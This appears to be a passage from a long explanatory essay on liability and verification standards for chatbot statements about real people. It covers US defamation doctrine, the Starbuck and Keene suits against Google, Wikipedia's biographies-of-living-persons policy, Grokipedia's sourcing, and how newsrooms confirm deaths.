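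A plaintiff would do best to point to specific precautions that were easy to take, such as the one-sentence reminder about shared names that stopped Luna's conflations in Wang and Song's experiment. The experiment used artificial texts, but a developer that knew of the result and left the sentence out would have trouble explaining why. Ordinary software can open a link before a chatbot shows it to a user. It can also run a search before the model accuses a named private person of a crime, and have the model abstain if the search finds nothing.

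No American court has decided which of these checks a developer must make. Evidence of what other companies do, which Walters failed to offer, would help a court decide but wouldn't settle the question. In the *T. J. Hooper* case (1932), a court held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios that could have warned them of a storm, even though most tugs had none. A court could similarly find a developer negligent for omitting a check that most developers omit.

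The plaintiff also has to show that the missing precaution caused the injury. Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* says negligence plaintiffs must establish a duty of care, a breach of it, and an injury that the breach caused. Causation is harder to prove when a model's answers vary at random, because the company can reply that a check catching half of all false accusations might still have missed this one.

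### Whose state of mind counts

Actual malice depends on what someone knew or doubted. Volokh argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) that the state of mind that matters is the company's, not its AI's. In *Sullivan*, the Supreme Court required that state of mind to belong to the people in the organisation who are responsible for the publication, so a plaintiff can't combine one employee's knowledge with another's actions.

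If a chatbot defames a public figure and the company had no warning, the public figure will almost always lose a defamation suit, however outrageous the accusation, because nobody at the company reads ordinary chatbot answers.

The usual shortcuts to proving actual malice also fail with language models. Courts accept fabrication as evidence because a reporter who invents a story knows that it is invented, but a model's invention doesn't show what any employee knew. Some of the computation inside a model may separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, as Anthropic found, but that is not an employee's belief either. The justices conceded in *St. Amant* that the standard rewards ignorance, and the reward is larger for a model's developer than it was for a politician on television. The developer can stay safe by never reading its model's answers about senators, because if it reads them it will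 find false ones and have to act on them.

A complaint removes much of that safety. In another post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh compares the company to a reporter who calls the subject of a story and hears that it is wrong and that he never pleaded guilty to any crime. If the reporter ignores this and publishes anyway, Volokh considers it textbook recklessness. He cites *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), in which nobody at a newspaper listened to available tapes that might have cleared the man it was accusing.

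Guilty people also deny accusations, and the Supreme Court accepted in *Harte-Hanks* that a newspaper need not believe every denial. But a newspaper usually has a source whose word it can weigh against the denial. If a model invented the accusation, the company has no such source, and it would discover this as soon as it checked for one.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist in Tennessee, campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. His complaint, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), alleges that since 2023 Google's models have generated fabricated claims of crimes and misconduct by him. Google does not contend that the statements at issue are true.

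According to the complaint, Starbuck learned in December 2023 that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was describing him as an admirer of a white supremacist. When he asked for sources, Bard listed articles, videos, social media posts and two books, all fabricated. He posted about it on X that day, tagging Google and its chief executive, and a Google employee contacted him to ask for details. In February 2024 he posted again, and a senior director on the Bard team started following his account. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help, without success, and had resigned. Starbuck sent written notices to Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025.

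He sued over 22 later outputs, dated from August 14 to October 17, 2025. Seventeen date from August, including five from August 14, two days after the second letter. The outputs falsely stated that women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had a criminal record. On four separate days, they placed him in the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The last one stated that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. For some of the claims, Google's Gemma chatbot cited articles that real news outlets had never published, and some of its links did not work. Google had merged Bard into Gemini more than a year before the first of the 22 outputs, although Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) described the suit as being about Bard.

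Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate and had not named "a single person who was actually misled", as Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) explained that at this stage she had to accept the allegations as true and ask only whether success was possible, not probable. Federal courts set a higher bar. In a recorded discussion of the case, Volokh and Bambauer (2026) singled out Delaware's unusually permissive pleading rules.

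Those rules matter most for two allegations that came from Google's own chatbot. Starbuck alleged that, according to one of the chatbot's answers, it had delivered false information about him to "approximately 2,843,917 unique users". Google pointed out that he was asking the court to believe one answer from a product he accused of constant falsehood. Adams replied that she could not assume the chatbot was never right, since the software might have tracked its users and counted them correctly. She inferred from the figure that people other than Starbuck had seen the 22 outputs. He also alleged that two people had approached him about things they had learned from Google's AI, and Adams accepted this as publication of the claims those two had seen.

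The figure is nearly worthless as evidence. A language model has no access to a count of its readers unless engineers provide it, and it can generate a false seven-digit number as easily as it can generate a wrong birthday.

The other allegation is that the chatbot, when probed, described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. If this were true, Google would have defamed Starbuck on purpose. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not disregard it before discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. Google suggested that manipulative prompts had produced the answer. Volokh, in The Volokh Conspiracy, called such answers red herrings that are no evidence of the facts or the law. Volokh's argument is stronger, because a model has no special access to its developers' motives. Internal emails or training instructions could prove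 such a bias, and discovery will show whether any exist.

The letters to the legal department are much stronger evidence. Adams had not seen them and did not know which statements, if any, they identified. She found it possible that they described the same falsehoods and reached people who were responsible for the outputs and could have acted but didn't. Google objected that the letters went to lawyers rather than to the engineers in charge. Adams was not convinced that the legal department had no responsibility for what the chatbot publishes, because running such a product is "certainly a team effort" and there are few precedents. If other judges agree, a company cannot protect itself by keeping complaints away from its engineers.

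The dates are a problem for Starbuck because both letters are older than all 22 outputs, so they can only have described earlier versions of the same claims. A letter about invented assault allegations would be good evidence against Google if the model repeated them a few days later, but weaker evidence about a shooting that first appeared in its outputs in October. Starbuck can answer that the letters warned Google of a pattern of its models inventing crimes when asked about him, and that Google could have restricted such answers altogether. Much of the case may depend on how specific notice has to be.

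Adams's ruling proves none of the allegations. The parties agreed, for this motion only, that Starbuck is a public figure, so at trial he will need clear and convincing evidence that the responsible people at Google knew the statements were false or were reckless about whether they were true. He will also need to show that other people read the statements, and his lawyer conceded that identifying the two people who approached him may be a problem. If most of the 22 outputs reached only Starbuck or people testing the chatbot for him, much of the case will fail, and the rest may resemble *Walters*.

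Starbuck had sued Meta six months earlier because its chatbot falsely stated that he took part in the January 6 riot. The parties settled, so no court ruled on Meta's fault. Google's models made the same false claim that August. By then, news coverage of the Meta suit had put Starbuck's name next to the riot in many more documents. This may have contributed to the Google models' error, though nobody has shown that it did.

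### Keene v. Google

The case of James Keene is simpler. Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he agreed to gather evidence in prison for the FBI against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Hall was later convicted, and Keene's conviction was expunged. Keene wrote a memoir about it, which became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

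In May and June 2025, according to Keene, people who searched for "Jimmy Keene net worth" or asked whether he was still alive got AI Overviews stating that he was serving life without parole. One added that the sentence was for murdering three women. The overviews cited Wikipedia, but the linked article didn't say this. They had probably confused Keene with Hall. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), which reproduces much of the ruling, reports that Keene complained on May 27, May 31 and after June 27. He alleges that Google apologised each time and blamed an AI error.

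Judge Thomas Durkin, of the federal court in Chicago, let most of the case proceed on September 14, 2026, but not the part about an overview that merely called Keene a convicted drug trafficker. Google again relied on *Walters*, but Durkin found the situation "wholly distinct". Riehl had chosen to use a chatbot and had ignored repeated warnings, he reasoned, whereas someone who searches a name on Google is looking for facts. Google described its overviews as starting points for further research, but Durkin thought their citations discouraged it by suggesting that the facts had already been checked.

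Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that, as a limited public figure (someone prominent on one issue), he must prove actual malice, and that he relies mainly on notice to prove it. He now alleges that on June 15, 2026, more than a year after his first complaint, an overview again stated that he was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina. He also alleges that overviews called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September. Google had not responded by mid-October.

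If Keene can prove the June 2026 overview, it is the best evidence of fault in either case, because the same product would have repeated the same false claim after Google had apologised for it. The "gun dealer" overview is less useful to him, because his 2025 complaints were about a life sentence and gave Google little reason to suspect that its software would later invent gun sales. Even for the life sentence, Keene has to show who sent the apologies. A support agent with no power over the overviews may not count as a person responsible for them, although Adams's reasoning about Google's lawyers would help Keene.

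### Defamation-grade as a rule for a model

Under the defamation-grade standard, a developer has almost no duties regarding a model's statements about public figures in the United States before the first complaint. It must not let through claims that its responsible staff know to be false or seriously doubt, but it doesn't have to give the model a source or make it search.

For a private person, the developer must also build in the precautions that a reasonable company would. These may include looking for a source, but a source is not required in itself. If the model makes an unsourced accusation despite reasonable checks, the developer has met the standard and the person has no claim. In England, the developer would need to be able to prove the accusation true, which in practice means having strong evidence before the model makes it. A developer with a single worldwide rule would have to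 follow the English one or risk losing cases there.

Volokh tentatively argues in the abstract of *Large Libel Models?* that, under American law, a company may act with actual malice if it is notified of a particular false statement and refuses to act, so companies would in practice need a system for blocking such statements. For a model, this means that once somebody credibly disputes a claim, the company has to look for evidence. If it finds none, the model must stop making the claim in any wording. A filter that blocks only the exact sentence would miss most repetitions, because the model words the claim differently each time.

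Some proposals would make notice a condition of all liability. The James Madison Institute's *AI Free Speech and Fitting LLMs into Existing Law* would require the injured person to identify the exact prompt and output, explain why the claim is false, and then show that the company failed to act within a reasonable time. This would give companies a clear duty and spare them lawsuits over errors they had no chance to fix. It would also remove private people's current protection against careless design, since a company could ignore even inexpensive precautions until someone complained. Requiring the exact prompt would be especially hard on private people. Starbuck and Keene could collect screenshots because they knew what to look for, but Oldcastle may never learn of the answer, let alone what the patient typed.

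## Verifiability: Wikipedia's rules on living people

A Wikipedia editor who wants to add an accusation against a living person needs a published source, even if nobody has complained and no court would call the editor careless for going without one. The rule covers public figures as well as private individuals. US law did not force it on Wikipedia, since Section 230 already shielded the site from most suits over what its users wrote.

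### The Seigenthaler hoax

On May 26, 2005, an anonymous user created a Wikipedia article about John Seigenthaler, an American journalist and former aide to Robert Kennedy. It said he had been suspected in the assassinations of both Kennedy brothers and had then lived in the Soviet Union for 13 years. It added the hedge "Nothing was ever proven". Three days later a volunteer corrected the spelling of "early" but changed nothing else.

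The article stayed up for four months, until a friend alerted Seigenthaler. Websites that copied Wikipedia's text kept it up for three more weeks. A manager at a Nashville delivery company eventually admitted writing it as a joke for a colleague. Seigenthaler didn't sue, but he described the affair in *USA Today*, and in December Wikipedia's editors created a separate policy for biographies of living people.

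Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, gave the reasoning in the subject line of an email to other editors in May 2006: "Zero information is preferred to misleading or false information". Editors usually tag a doubtful sentence "citation needed", but if a suspicious claim would be libellous if false, Wales asked them to delete it and raise it on the article's discussion page. Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy still quoted Wales's emails on the subject in May 2024.

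In April 2009 the board of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, unanimously approved a statement titled *Biographies of living people*. The board said that employers and neighbours who search for a person often find Wikipedia first. It thought volunteers handled flattery and ordinary vandalism fairly well, but that persistent smears were hard to detect and articles about marginally known people improved slowly, if at all. The board urged Wikipedias in every language to adopt a policy on living people and to treat anyone who complained with "patience, kindness, and respect".

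Wikipedia's editors considered including the principle "do no harm" in the policy on living people but rejected it as incompatible with neutrality, according to Wikipedia's essay on avoiding harm. A well-documented scandal therefore belongs in a politician's biography even if it harms the politician. A language model that followed Wikipedia's approach would also have to report the scandal.

### The rules as conditions on an answer

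In its May 2024 wording, the policy covers every mention of a living person on the site, including those in drafts and on editors' discussion pages. That weakens the argument a developer might make that a chat is too informal for an encyclopedia's rules.

Wikipedia editors must remove a contentious claim immediately, without discussion, if it has no source or a poor one. A model following the same rule would leave the claim out unless a reliable source supports it. Adding "I could not verify this" would not be enough because, like Wikipedia's "citation needed" tag, it leaves the claim in place. The rule applies to flattering and neutral claims as well as damaging ones, whereas defamation law covers only damaging ones. If a chatbot invents a medical degree for Maren Oldcastle, it hasn't defamed her, but a patient may trust her with an injury she isn't trained to treat.

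On Wikipedia, whoever adds or restores a claim must supply evidence for it. By the same rule, a model can't justify a claim just because nothing contradicts it. A user's question, such as "Wasn't she suspended?", isn't evidence either. The Munich court placed a similar burden on Google for the most damaging claims in its AI Overviews.

The source also has to support the claim as written. Editors may not combine sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states. Suppose one page reports that Oldcastle's practice closed for a month in 2019, and another reports that the licensing board suspended a local physiotherapist that year. An editor may not conclude that the board suspended Oldcastle. This rule would restrict language models heavily, because they use retrieval mostly to combine pages into one fluent answer. A workable version for models would let them combine uncontroversial facts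 but require any accusation, including the name of the accused, to appear in full in a single source.

Editors may use blogs, social media posts and other self-published material about a living person only if that person wrote it, and the material must not be unduly self-serving or make claims about other people. A model following this rule could take the name of Oldcastle's university from her website, but not her opinion of a rival practice. Tabloid stories alone can't support contentious claims.

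Wikipedia also bars editors from using court records and other public documents to support claims about living people, although such a document may supplement a reliable secondary source that has already discussed it. One good reason to apply this rule to models is that a program that searches court files by name can easily find the wrong person. But if the licensing board did suspend Oldcastle, its own register is the most dependable place for a patient to find out, and a model that followed Wikipedia would have to disregard the register until a newspaper reported the suspension. An encyclopedia can do without the register because it doesn't need an article about Oldcastle. It would make more sense for a chatbot to send the patient to the register, or to quote it after matching Oldcastle's licence number or address.

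Editors need several reliable third-party sources to include an allegation about a public figure. If major newspapers report that a politician had an affair and he denies it, the Wikipedia article may state only that he was accused of it, and should include his denial. To meet this standard, a model would have to find at least two independent reports, keep the word "alleged", and search for a denial. Trying to open the cited articles would have prevented some of the claims about Robby Starbuck, because the news outlets had never published those articles.

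For people who are not public figures, Wikipedia editors must "seriously consider" leaving out material suggesting that the person has committed or been accused of a crime, unless a court has convicted them. The rule does not ban such material, but if models left it out by default, they would not report dropped charges as if they were still pending.

The privacy rules can exclude even a fact that is true and well sourced. Editors may give a full birth date only if reliable sources have published it widely, or if the person evidently doesn't mind. If the person objects or is barely notable, editors should give only the year. When reliable sources disagree about the date, editors must list every date rather than choose the most likely one. They may not include home addresses or phone numbers, and they may name relatives only when the name is properly sourced and readers need it. A model should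 likewise give a private detail only if it is accurate and relevant to the question, and the chatbot that gave Kalai three different birthdays should not have given any.

Wikipedia's rules on living people do not normally cover companies. Only its ordinary sourcing rules would have applied to the Munich publishers and Wolf River Electric, but the stricter rules would have covered the four Wolf River officers whom the overviews named.

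Volunteer editors revise the rules continually. Bri, Smallbones and Soni (2025) reported in *Latest news from Centralized discussions* that by May 2025 editors had agreed to rewrite Wikipedia's general section on self-published sources but not on what it should say. In August 2026, Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49 (2026) reported in *Again and Again* that editors had since amended the criteria for speedy deletion, which needs no prior debate, to cover "unambiguously LLM-generated pages".

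### Verifiable claims and true claims

A claim is verifiable, in Wikipedia's sense, if a reader can find it in a reliable published source, even if the claim is false. In February 2009, just before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg became Germany's economics minister, an anonymous user of the German Wikipedia added an invented name, "Wilhelm", to his long list of forenames. Newspapers and news sites copied the list. Wikipedia editors could then cite the press as a source for "Wilhelm", which made the name verifiable.

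Claims about people outside the news are often true but unverifiable. *Princ-wiki-a Mathematica* (2024), a guide to editing Wikipedia's mathematics articles, warns that independent coverage of a living mathematician's work often doesn't exist yet. If everyone in a small field knows that a colleague found the key idea behind a theorem, but nobody independent has written about it, an editor still has to leave the claim out.

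Checking an answer against a source therefore tests whether the source supports the answer, not whether the source is right. This check still catches many errors. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, examined the article on the singer Feist in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the language model Grok. The article stated that her father had died in May 2021 and cited a 2017 list of the best Canadian indie rock songs. He was alive in 2017, so the list could not have mentioned his death. A program that compared the two dates would have rejected the citation, whether or not the claim was true.

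A model that relies on reputable sources will reproduce their slant. *Complicating Wisdom of Crowds* analysed the news sources that editors cite in Wikipedia biographies of elected US officials and found a moderate but significant tilt towards liberal outlets. Every sentence in such a biography can be accurate even if the choice of scandals is unbalanced. Verifiability does little to prevent this, so editors rely on a separate rule about balance, which is much harder to check automatically.

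### Who checks, and when

Editors are supposed to find a source before they save a change, but on most articles nobody else checks the change before readers see it. Other volunteers look through recent changes and undo the bad ones. Anyone may delete an unsourced contentious claim about a living person, and Wikipedia's usual limit on repeatedly undoing other editors' changes doesn't apply. Administrators can lock an article or block an editor who keeps restoring such a claim. If an article about a living person cites no source for any of its statements, any editor can propose deleting it, and an administrator may remove it after seven days if nobody has added a source. Administrators can delete unsourced attack pages immediately.

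When editors can't settle a dispute on an article's discussion page, they take it to Wikipedia's biographies of living persons noticeboard. Editors there must link to a defamatory passage rather than paste it in, so that asking for help doesn't spread the accusation. A developer could do the same with complaints about a model, because a complaint form or public incident log that repeats the false claim creates another page where people can find it by searching.

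Wikipedia has tried checking edits before readers see them. In January 2009, vandals falsely reported the deaths of US senators Robert Byrd and Edward Kennedy in their Wikipedia articles. Wales then urged the English Wikipedia to adopt a system already used by the German one, which hides new edits from the public until an experienced editor approves them. English editors tried it in 2010, removed it in 2011 and voted to bring it back in 2012. By 2021 they were not using it widely on biographies of living people, and nobody was maintaining the software. Wikipedia's standard therefore relies mostly on the person who adds a claim, and then on a check after publication.

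The philosopher P. D. Magnus tested that later check by planting falsehoods in biographies of philosophers. Volunteers corrected between a third and a half of them within 48 hours, with a median response time of two hours and 15 minutes, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *48 hours on wikipedia* (2008). Corrections took about twice as long in a group of less prominent articles. *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (Magnus, 2023) repeated the test and found "surprisingly similar" results. The test was small, and the planted claims were minor, so volunteers might have removed an accusation of murder sooner. But the results and the Seigenthaler hoax both suggest that volunteers either spot a falsehood within hours or may miss it for a long time.

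Editors are even slower to respond when a source proves unreliable after someone has cited it. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) found that editors took a median of nearly four years to remove citations of retracted scientific papers or flag them visibly in the article, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*. A biography that cites a newspaper report has the same weakness, since the newspaper may correct its report years later without any Wikipedia editor noticing. In principle, a model can do better because it can check for a correction every time it answers.

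### How accurate the articles are

The best-known test of Wikipedia, run by the journal *Nature* in 2005, covered science articles, not people's reputations. Experts compared 42 Wikipedia articles with their counterparts in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, without knowing which was which. They found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*, with four serious errors in each. The review *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026) reports that later studies with larger samples suggest Wikipedia typically surpasses general encyclopedias such as *Britannica*.

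The clearest figures on the accuracy of biographies come from a study of American politicians. Brown (2011), in *Wikipedia as a Data Source for Political Scientists*, checked candidates' previous political experience against news archives and a biographical directory, choosing this fact because every article on a candidate ought to contain it. Of the 246 major-party candidates for state governor between 1998 and 2008, 230 had an article, and Brown found no error on that fact in any of them. With a sample this size, the true error rate could still be a little over 1%.

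The gaps were much larger than the errors. Sixteen of the candidates had no article. Among 7,361 state legislators serving in late 2009, only 48% had one, and leaders and members with large districts were more likely to have one. Magnus cites a similar pattern in George Bragues's 2007 examination of the entries on seven famous philosophers, which found significant omissions but no outright errors. Wikipedia's accuracy on people therefore depends partly on leaving out people about whom little has been published.

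Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) report newer, less favorable results in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. They drew 700 individual facts at random from the English Wikipedia and had a language model search the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. The model flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed contradictions for 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample (±1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence).

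That figure is a minimum for contradictions, because the search could have missed some, but it isn't an error rate. When two articles disagree, the sampled fact may be the correct one. But the method can't detect a false claim that no other article mentions, which would include most invented claims about obscure people. Many of the contradictions are minor. In a separate collection from the same project, more than half of the contradictions were numerical, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a date.

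None of these studies measured how often Wikipedia contains a false accusation, which is the most important question for a person with an article. Brown checked a fact that few people would dispute. Semnani and colleagues sampled all subjects, so few of their 700 facts can have been damaging claims about living people. The evidence supports treating Wikipedia as a good source for a governor's career. It doesn't show that the living-persons policy works better than Wikipedia's ordinary rules, because nobody has compared similar articles with and without it.

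### What happens when a model writes the encyclopedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. It is a rough test of whether a model can meet an encyclopedia's standard by adding citations. Readers can suggest corrections but can't edit the articles.

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected 883,858 Grokipedia articles within days of the site's launch and compared their sources with Wikipedia's. Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources overall, but 5.5% of its articles cited at least one website on Wikipedia's blacklist, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's articles. The share was 11.7% among Grokipedia articles not marked as adapted from Wikipedia. The comparison is somewhat biased towards Wikipedia because its own editors wrote the blacklist, but ratings from outside experts gave a similar result.

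An October 2026 revision of *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) found the same difference in a newer sample of 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles and their Grokipedia counterparts. Wikipedia had 34.0 citations per 1,000 words and Grokipedia 21.8. User-generated material, such as posts and personal blogs, made up 4.9 times as large a share of Grokipedia's citations as of Wikipedia's. The number of citations in a Grokipedia article also rose almost in proportion to its length, while Wikipedia's varied much more from article to article. This may be because human editors add sources where somebody is likely to object, whereas Grok spreads them evenly. The study didn't test this explanation or check whether the citations supported the text.

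In *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* (2026), the reporter Charlie Savage checked Grokipedia's article about himself. He found that the section on controversies cited articles that didn't exist and turned real episodes into stories about bias, while the ordinary biographical facts were correct. Savage suspects that Grok had to supply conservative criticism of every subject and invented some where it found too little. The errors were concentrated in the part of the article where Wikipedia's policy is strictest, which an average error rate for the whole article would not have shown.

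Savage (2026) recounts in *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* that Grok later corrected most of the false material, after a pseudonymous reader proposed an experiment and helped with it. Under Wikipedia's policy, Savage could have deleted the claims himself, and anyone restoring them would have needed a source.

### Where the translation fails

Grokipedia has pages, but a chatbot has no shared text that a volunteer could correct for the next reader. On Wikipedia, anyone can open an article's history and see which account added a claim, when, and with what source. A claim that a model produces from its training has no such record, because it has no single origin. If the model uses retrieval, the company can record its searches and the pages it retrieved, which is a reasonable substitute for a citation history. But Oldcastle can't see those records, and she can't watch for new claims as she could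 with an article.

No second person reads a language model's answer before or soon after the user does. Magnus's blog post *It took me years to write it* (2023) argues that Wikipedia became acceptable partly because its community changed its culture and practices, and that a system like ChatGPT has no culture or practices in the same way. The nearest equivalent to a second reader is a second program that holds each answer for a few seconds and removes unsupported accusations, much like the German Wikipedia's approval of edits. This program could apply the rules more consistently than volunteers do, but if it is another language model with similar training, it may mix up the same two people as the first.

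Wikipedia also avoids most of the people chatbot users ask about, because it requires significant independent coverage for an article and discourages articles on obscure people known for a single event. A chatbot is asked about Oldcastle whether or not anyone has written about her. If it strictly applied an encyclopedia's standard, it could rely only on her own website and perhaps one newspaper report, and would have to decline to answer the rest. Grok takes the opposite approach. A writer in Prospect who gets little press coverage notes that an AI told to write an encyclopedia entry will produce a very long one anyway.

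Finally, the rule about several independent sources works only if somebody can tell whether they are independent. Wikipedia's policy warns editors about circular reporting, in which a publication copies a claim from Wikipedia and editors then cite that publication to support the claim. A person can sometimes catch this by comparing dates and wording. A model that finds the same accusation on five pages may treat it as well supported, even if four of them copied the fifth. The model's own earlier answers can also become sources. If somebody posts a chatbot's invented suspension of Oldcastle on a local forum and a small news site repeats it, the next search will return two sources for a claim that had none. Before counting them as two, the model would have to trace each back to someone who had seen the board's decision, which is closer to how a newsroom confirms a story than to how an encyclopedia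 cites one.

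## Confirmation: how newsrooms check a death and write a life

Under the confirmation standard, a reporter who hears that somebody has died has to reach a person in a position to know, such as a relative, a doctor or a funeral director. Finding a second website that mentions the death isn't enough. Newsrooms apply this standard most strictly to deaths, even though the law requires almost no care from people who write about the dead.

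### What the law leaves out

In most of the United States, nobody can sue over a lie about a dead person, not even the heirs. Washington Monthly (2026), reviewing a book on obituaries by the New York Times reporter Sam Roberts, mentions one exception, Rhode Island, which gives the estate a right to sue, limited to the first three months after the death. In England, under a 1934 act, most of a person's legal claims pass to the estate, but a defamation claim ends when the person dies.

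A false report that a living person has died usually isn't defamatory, because there is nothing shameful about dying. In *Decker v. Princeton Packet* (1989), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that a newspaper had not defamed a living woman by printing her obituary without checking it. English courts would probably agree, because they ask whether a statement lowers a person in the eyes of reasonable people.

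An obituary can defame the living people it mentions. The Telegraph once apologised for suggesting, in an obituary of Lady Jeanne Campbell, that a man might be her daughter's father. According to the correction, which Jewish Journal (2007) reprinted, he was the daughter's brother-in-law and had been five when she was born. A false death report can also include a damaging detail, such as a drug overdose, and a living person can sue over a harsh obituary published too early.

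A developer that followed only the defamation-grade standard could let its model declare almost anybody dead. Newsrooms have practical reasons to be stricter. A false death report frightens the person's friends, and readers soon find out that the paper was wrong.

### Who confirms a death

In *Sam Roberts and Geoff Bennett discuss the art of obituary writing*, Roberts said that nine reporters at The New York Times write obituaries. They may call the family within hours of a death. One Times obituary writer told The Paris Review that only about three families had ever refused to talk. Families and the publicists of public figures often call the paper first.

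The published obituary then names the person who confirmed the death, typically in a sentence such as "Her son David confirmed the death." This shows readers where the information came from and gives editors someone to call if doubts arise.

In December 2003 the Times printed an obituary of Katharine Sergava, a dancer from the original cast of *Oklahoma!*, who was still alive. The choreographer Gemze de Lappe told Playbill that Sergava was living in a nursing home in Manhattan (*Friends Say Oklahoma! Dancer Katharine Sergava Is Alive Despite Times Obit*). The Times had relied on an obituary in London's *Daily Telegraph* instead of reaching somebody who knew her. A Wikipedia editor could have cited two respected newspapers for her death, even though one had copied the other.

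Naming the source also helps an editor trace a mistake. In 1895 the *British Chess Magazine* wrongly reported the death of the player Heinrich Schlemm. Its editors then admitted they had taken the news from a German or Austrian journal but could not remember which, as *Chess and Untimely Death Notices* recounts.

Two sources are not enough to confirm a death if neither is in a position to know. In January 2011 a gunman shot the US congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords, and the radio network NPR reported that she had died. She was in surgery and survived. NPR had two government sources, one in the county sheriff's department, but only somebody at the hospital could have confirmed her condition.

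When a monarch dies, the royal family is the obvious source of confirmation. The Washington Post updated its obituary of Elizabeth II when news came that she was under medical supervision. It then waited for the royal family's announcement and published one minute later, according to Poynter (2022). Under the BBC's editorial guidelines, relatives should not learn of a death from a broadcast.

A newspaper's advertising department is sometimes stricter about confirming a death than its newsroom. Craig Silverman's *Death by Obiticide* (CJR, 2008) explains that a paid death notice needs confirmation from a funeral home or a relative, while a news story does not always need it. Silverman once helped a friend try to place a notice for a "Mr. Hamburgler" in a Canadian newspaper by phoning and posing as the owner of a funeral home. The paper rejected the notice after finding no listing for the business.

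Even a real funeral home can be wrong. The Bangor Daily News in Maine printed an obituary of Anne Hathaway of Orono after the death of Ann Hathaway of Bangor. Both women had arranged their funerals with the same firm, and an employee had pulled the wrong file. Because the other details about Anne Hathaway were correct, checking her age or address would not have revealed the mistake, but calling her family would have.

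Relatives know whether somebody died but are less reliable about the cause. Times reporters must ask for it, and the paper advises them to check official records because families often get it wrong, according to Washington Monthly. The Times doesn't accept old age as a cause, but it lets reporters leave the cause out if the person was older than about 87.

### Writing the life in advance

Large newsrooms write many obituaries while the subjects are still alive. The Times had some 1,900 on file when its obituaries editor, Bill McDonald, spoke to a journalists' club, according to Andelman's *Exactly Who Gets a Coveted Times Obit*. Poynter (2022) put the Washington Post's total at roughly 900, and the Associated Press had 300 to 400 for entertainers alone. Reporters can therefore check the facts of a life without a deadline, and when the subject dies they mainly have to confirm the death.

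Advance obituaries go out of date. Stephen Bates, who wrote the Guardian's obituary of the queen, tries to update his 40 to 50 other obituaries once or twice a year. The AP had to revise its obituary of the music producer Phil Spector after a court convicted him of murder.

Reporters disagree about how far to involve the subject. Alden Whitman, a Times obituary writer, interviewed people for their own obituaries. A later Times writer, in an interview quoted in *The last word* (Wei, 2014), explains that they were candid because nothing would appear until they were dead. Bates generally avoids interviewing subjects, their friends or their relatives because he wants an independent assessment. Reporters who work this way rely on experts, earlier news stories, biographies and memoirs. In Vice's *It's Easy to Die but Not Easy to Get Your Obituary*, a Times obituary writer objected to regional papers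 that reprint a press handout as a news story.

Families also leave things out. Timothy Noah, who wrote the Washington Monthly review, didn't notify the newspapers when his father died, because they would have dwelt on a 1950s scandal over rigged quiz shows. He wrote the obituary himself and mentioned the scandal well below the top. Roberts made a similar choice in a news obituary of the congressman Charles Rangel, whom the House of Representatives had censured late in his career. In WWNO's *Veteran journalist Sam Roberts discusses the art of the obit* (2026), Roberts explains that he put the censure in the fourth or fifth paragraph because it should not define Rangel's life. A newsroom can confirm a censure by phone, but must use its own judgment about how prominent to make it. The same judgment is needed when a chatbot answers "Who is X?" in three sentences, which leave less room to put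 a scandal in proportion.

### How premature obituaries get out

Newsrooms that keep finished obituaries on file can publish one by accident. In 2008 the news agency Bloomberg sent out a 17-page obituary of Steve Jobs, the head of Apple. It withdrew the text in less than a minute, but the false news went around the world, according to The Hook's *Death sentences*. Radio France Internationale accidentally published about 100 advance obituaries in 2020. iMediaEthics' *UK Telegraph Posts Prince Philip Death News, but he's alive* lists similar mistakes by *People* magazine, about the actor Kirk Douglas, and by *Der Spiegel*, about the former president George H. W. Bush. In these cases nobody had tried to confirm the deaths, because nobody had meant to publish yet. Publishing software would have prevented the mistakes if it had required an editor to enter the name of someone who had confirmed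 the death before it released an obituary.

Other false deaths appear in passing, in articles that obituary desks don't handle. The Observer called John F. Kennedy's speechwriter Ted Sorensen "the late" in its books pages, and Newsday reported in an article about autism that a man had died in a care home, though he was alive and living with his father in Brooklyn. Chatbots are especially prone to this error because they may mention a death while answering a question about something else.

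Newspapers usually correct a false report of a death in print, but practice varies online. After the Daily Mail wrongly described the father of the British politician Fiona Bruce as dead, it changed the web article without telling readers. Its library also marked the archived newspaper article so that nobody would repeat the mistake, according to iMediaEthics. If a chatbot retrieved an old copy of the article, that copy would not include the mark.

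### Living people whom software declared dead

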